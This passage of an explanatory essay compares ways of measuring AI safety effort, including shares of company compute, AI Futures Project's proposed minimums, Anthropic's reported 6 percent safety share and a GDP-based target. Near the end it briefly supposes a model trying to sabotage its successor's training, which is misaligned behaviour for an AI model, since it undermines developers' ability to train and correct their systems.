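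The table takes one third of different bases for two companies in 2025. The Anthropic figures come from Epoch AI's breakdown of the company's projected expenses, which does not separate research staff from other costs.

| Base | Amount, $ billion | One third, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research compute | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, research compute and staff | 4.1–7.0 | 1.4–2.3 |
| Anthropic, all compute | 6.8 | 2.3 |
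| Anthropic, all spending | 9.7 | 3.2 |
| Alphabet, R&D expenses | 61.1 | 20.4 |
| Alphabet, capital spending | 91.4 | 30.5 |

The second row is closest to what Bengio and colleagues asked of Anthropic. Alphabet has no equivalent, because its R&D expenses also cover work outside AI. Capital spending is the worst base, because it rises with the building boom. A third of Alphabet's capital spending was $10.5 billion in 2022, less than a third of its R&D expenses, and would be $65 billion or more in 2026 under the company's guidance.

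Even the smallest sum in the table, $1.4 billion, would employ about 2,300 people at $600,000 each, McAleese's upper estimate of the cost of a researcher. That is nearly four times the whole technical safety headcount, so Anthropic would have to put most of the money into compute instead.

### Targets and disclosures in 2026

The most detailed recent proposal uses a company's whole stock of compute as the denominator. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government require AI companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

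A quarter of the company's total compute is a much stricter requirement than the third of research compute that Bengio and colleagues wanted, even though the fraction is smaller. Under these rules research gets 30 percent of total compute, and safety's 25 percent comes out of that, so safety gets 83 percent of research compute. A third of research compute would be only 10 percent of the total.

AI Futures Project proposes a way to avoid having to distinguish safety research from capability research. Auditors would mainly check that the company publishes the code and results produced with its safety compute. A company that used that compute for capability research would pay for all of it and share the findings with its rivals. But researchers might avoid experiments on the company's newest methods, because publishing would reveal them. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about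 5 percent and raise it if the system worked.

Anthropic has since published a figure with a clear base, which the other leading developers do not seem to have done. It released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September and plans to let outside evaluators monitor the measures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6 percent of the company's AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, and AI-led research used about 12 percent. The estimate covers one week and relies on what Gan calls best-effort labels.

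Anthropic's accounts, which Gan also uses, allow a rough conversion to other bases. At most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. The other 73 percent or more covered research, free users and internal use. If research took 73 percent, then safety, at 6 percent of research compute, took about 4.4 percent of all compute. Anthropic would then be close to AI Futures Project's starting minimum, but it would need more than five times as much safety compute to reach one third of research compute.

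Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter. At the same percentages, about $240 million of that went to safety research, which is over 40 percent of what donors gave to AI safety in all of 2025.

Other commitments have a weaker base or none. OpenAI's capacity soon outgrew the base used for its 2023 pledge. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to monitor their models and accept independent audits, but Gan notes that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety.

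Even a clear rule would be hard to apply to Google and Meta. Epoch AI tries to separate their frontier AI work from core business such as recommending advertisements, but says the boundary is not clear-cut. It is unsure how much of Google DeepMind's compute supports the core business. A company with both kinds of work could change its safety share by reclassifying a project, without changing any research.

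### National income as the base

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks what a whole country should spend. In Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the starting point is the value that American policymakers place on saving a life, about $10 million. To avoid a 1 percent risk of death, that implies paying:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

This is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, the amount is $5,000 a year, or around 5 percent of GDP. Jones then builds a model that also accounts for how well the spending works. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified, even if people place no value on future generations.

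Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a comparison. He calculates that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts put the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI over the next decade at least that high.

American GDP is roughly $30 trillion, so 1 percent is about $300 billion a year. That is more than 500 times what donors gave to AI safety in 2025, and nearly as much as all private investment in AI worldwide that year. A target of 1 percent of GDP would hardly change if AI companies doubled or halved their spending, unlike a target based on research budgets or capital spending.

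The sum depends on the assumption that spending can reduce risk. At $600,000 a person, $300 billion would employ half a million safety researchers, about as many as the AI authors and inventors Zeki counted in 21 countries. Research could not absorb that much money for many years. But the cost of Covid was mostly lost economic activity, so the income a country gave up by developing AI more slowly could also count towards Jones's total.

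### One headline number

The best argument for a single headline measure is that it would stop people from picking whichever number suits their case. Economists often criticise the official rates of inflation and unemployment, but because the definitions are fixed, everyone can see whether those rates are getting better or worse. A legal target also needs one number that an auditor can check.

The strongest candidate is safety's share of research compute at each leading developer. Its numerator and denominator use the same units, it excludes advertising and serving customers, and Anthropic has shown that a company can estimate it.

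A compute share would still undercount safety work that depends more on people than on chips. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models, so the share does not show total effort. A company could also raise its figure by relabelling ordinary product testing as safety. The measure would leave out the non-profits and universities where many safety researchers work, and would not show a donor whether another dollar was useful.

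AI Futures Project has a more basic objection, that every share, including its own compute minimums, is an imperfect stand-in for the risk that matters. A company that catches a model trying to sabotage its successor's training should withdraw the model until it has a fix, but its safety share would be the same whether or not it did. The group would rather have independent assessors estimate each company's risk and cap it, perhaps at around 1 percent a month on average. It admits that such estimates are subjective and that companies would press the assessors for low ones.

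A headline number therefore makes sense for holding companies to a promise, but not for judging how safe AI is. Publishing the share of each company's research staff who work on safety next to the share of its research compute used for safety would make the promise harder to game. A company that relabelled a large computing job as safety would raise its compute share but not its staff share.
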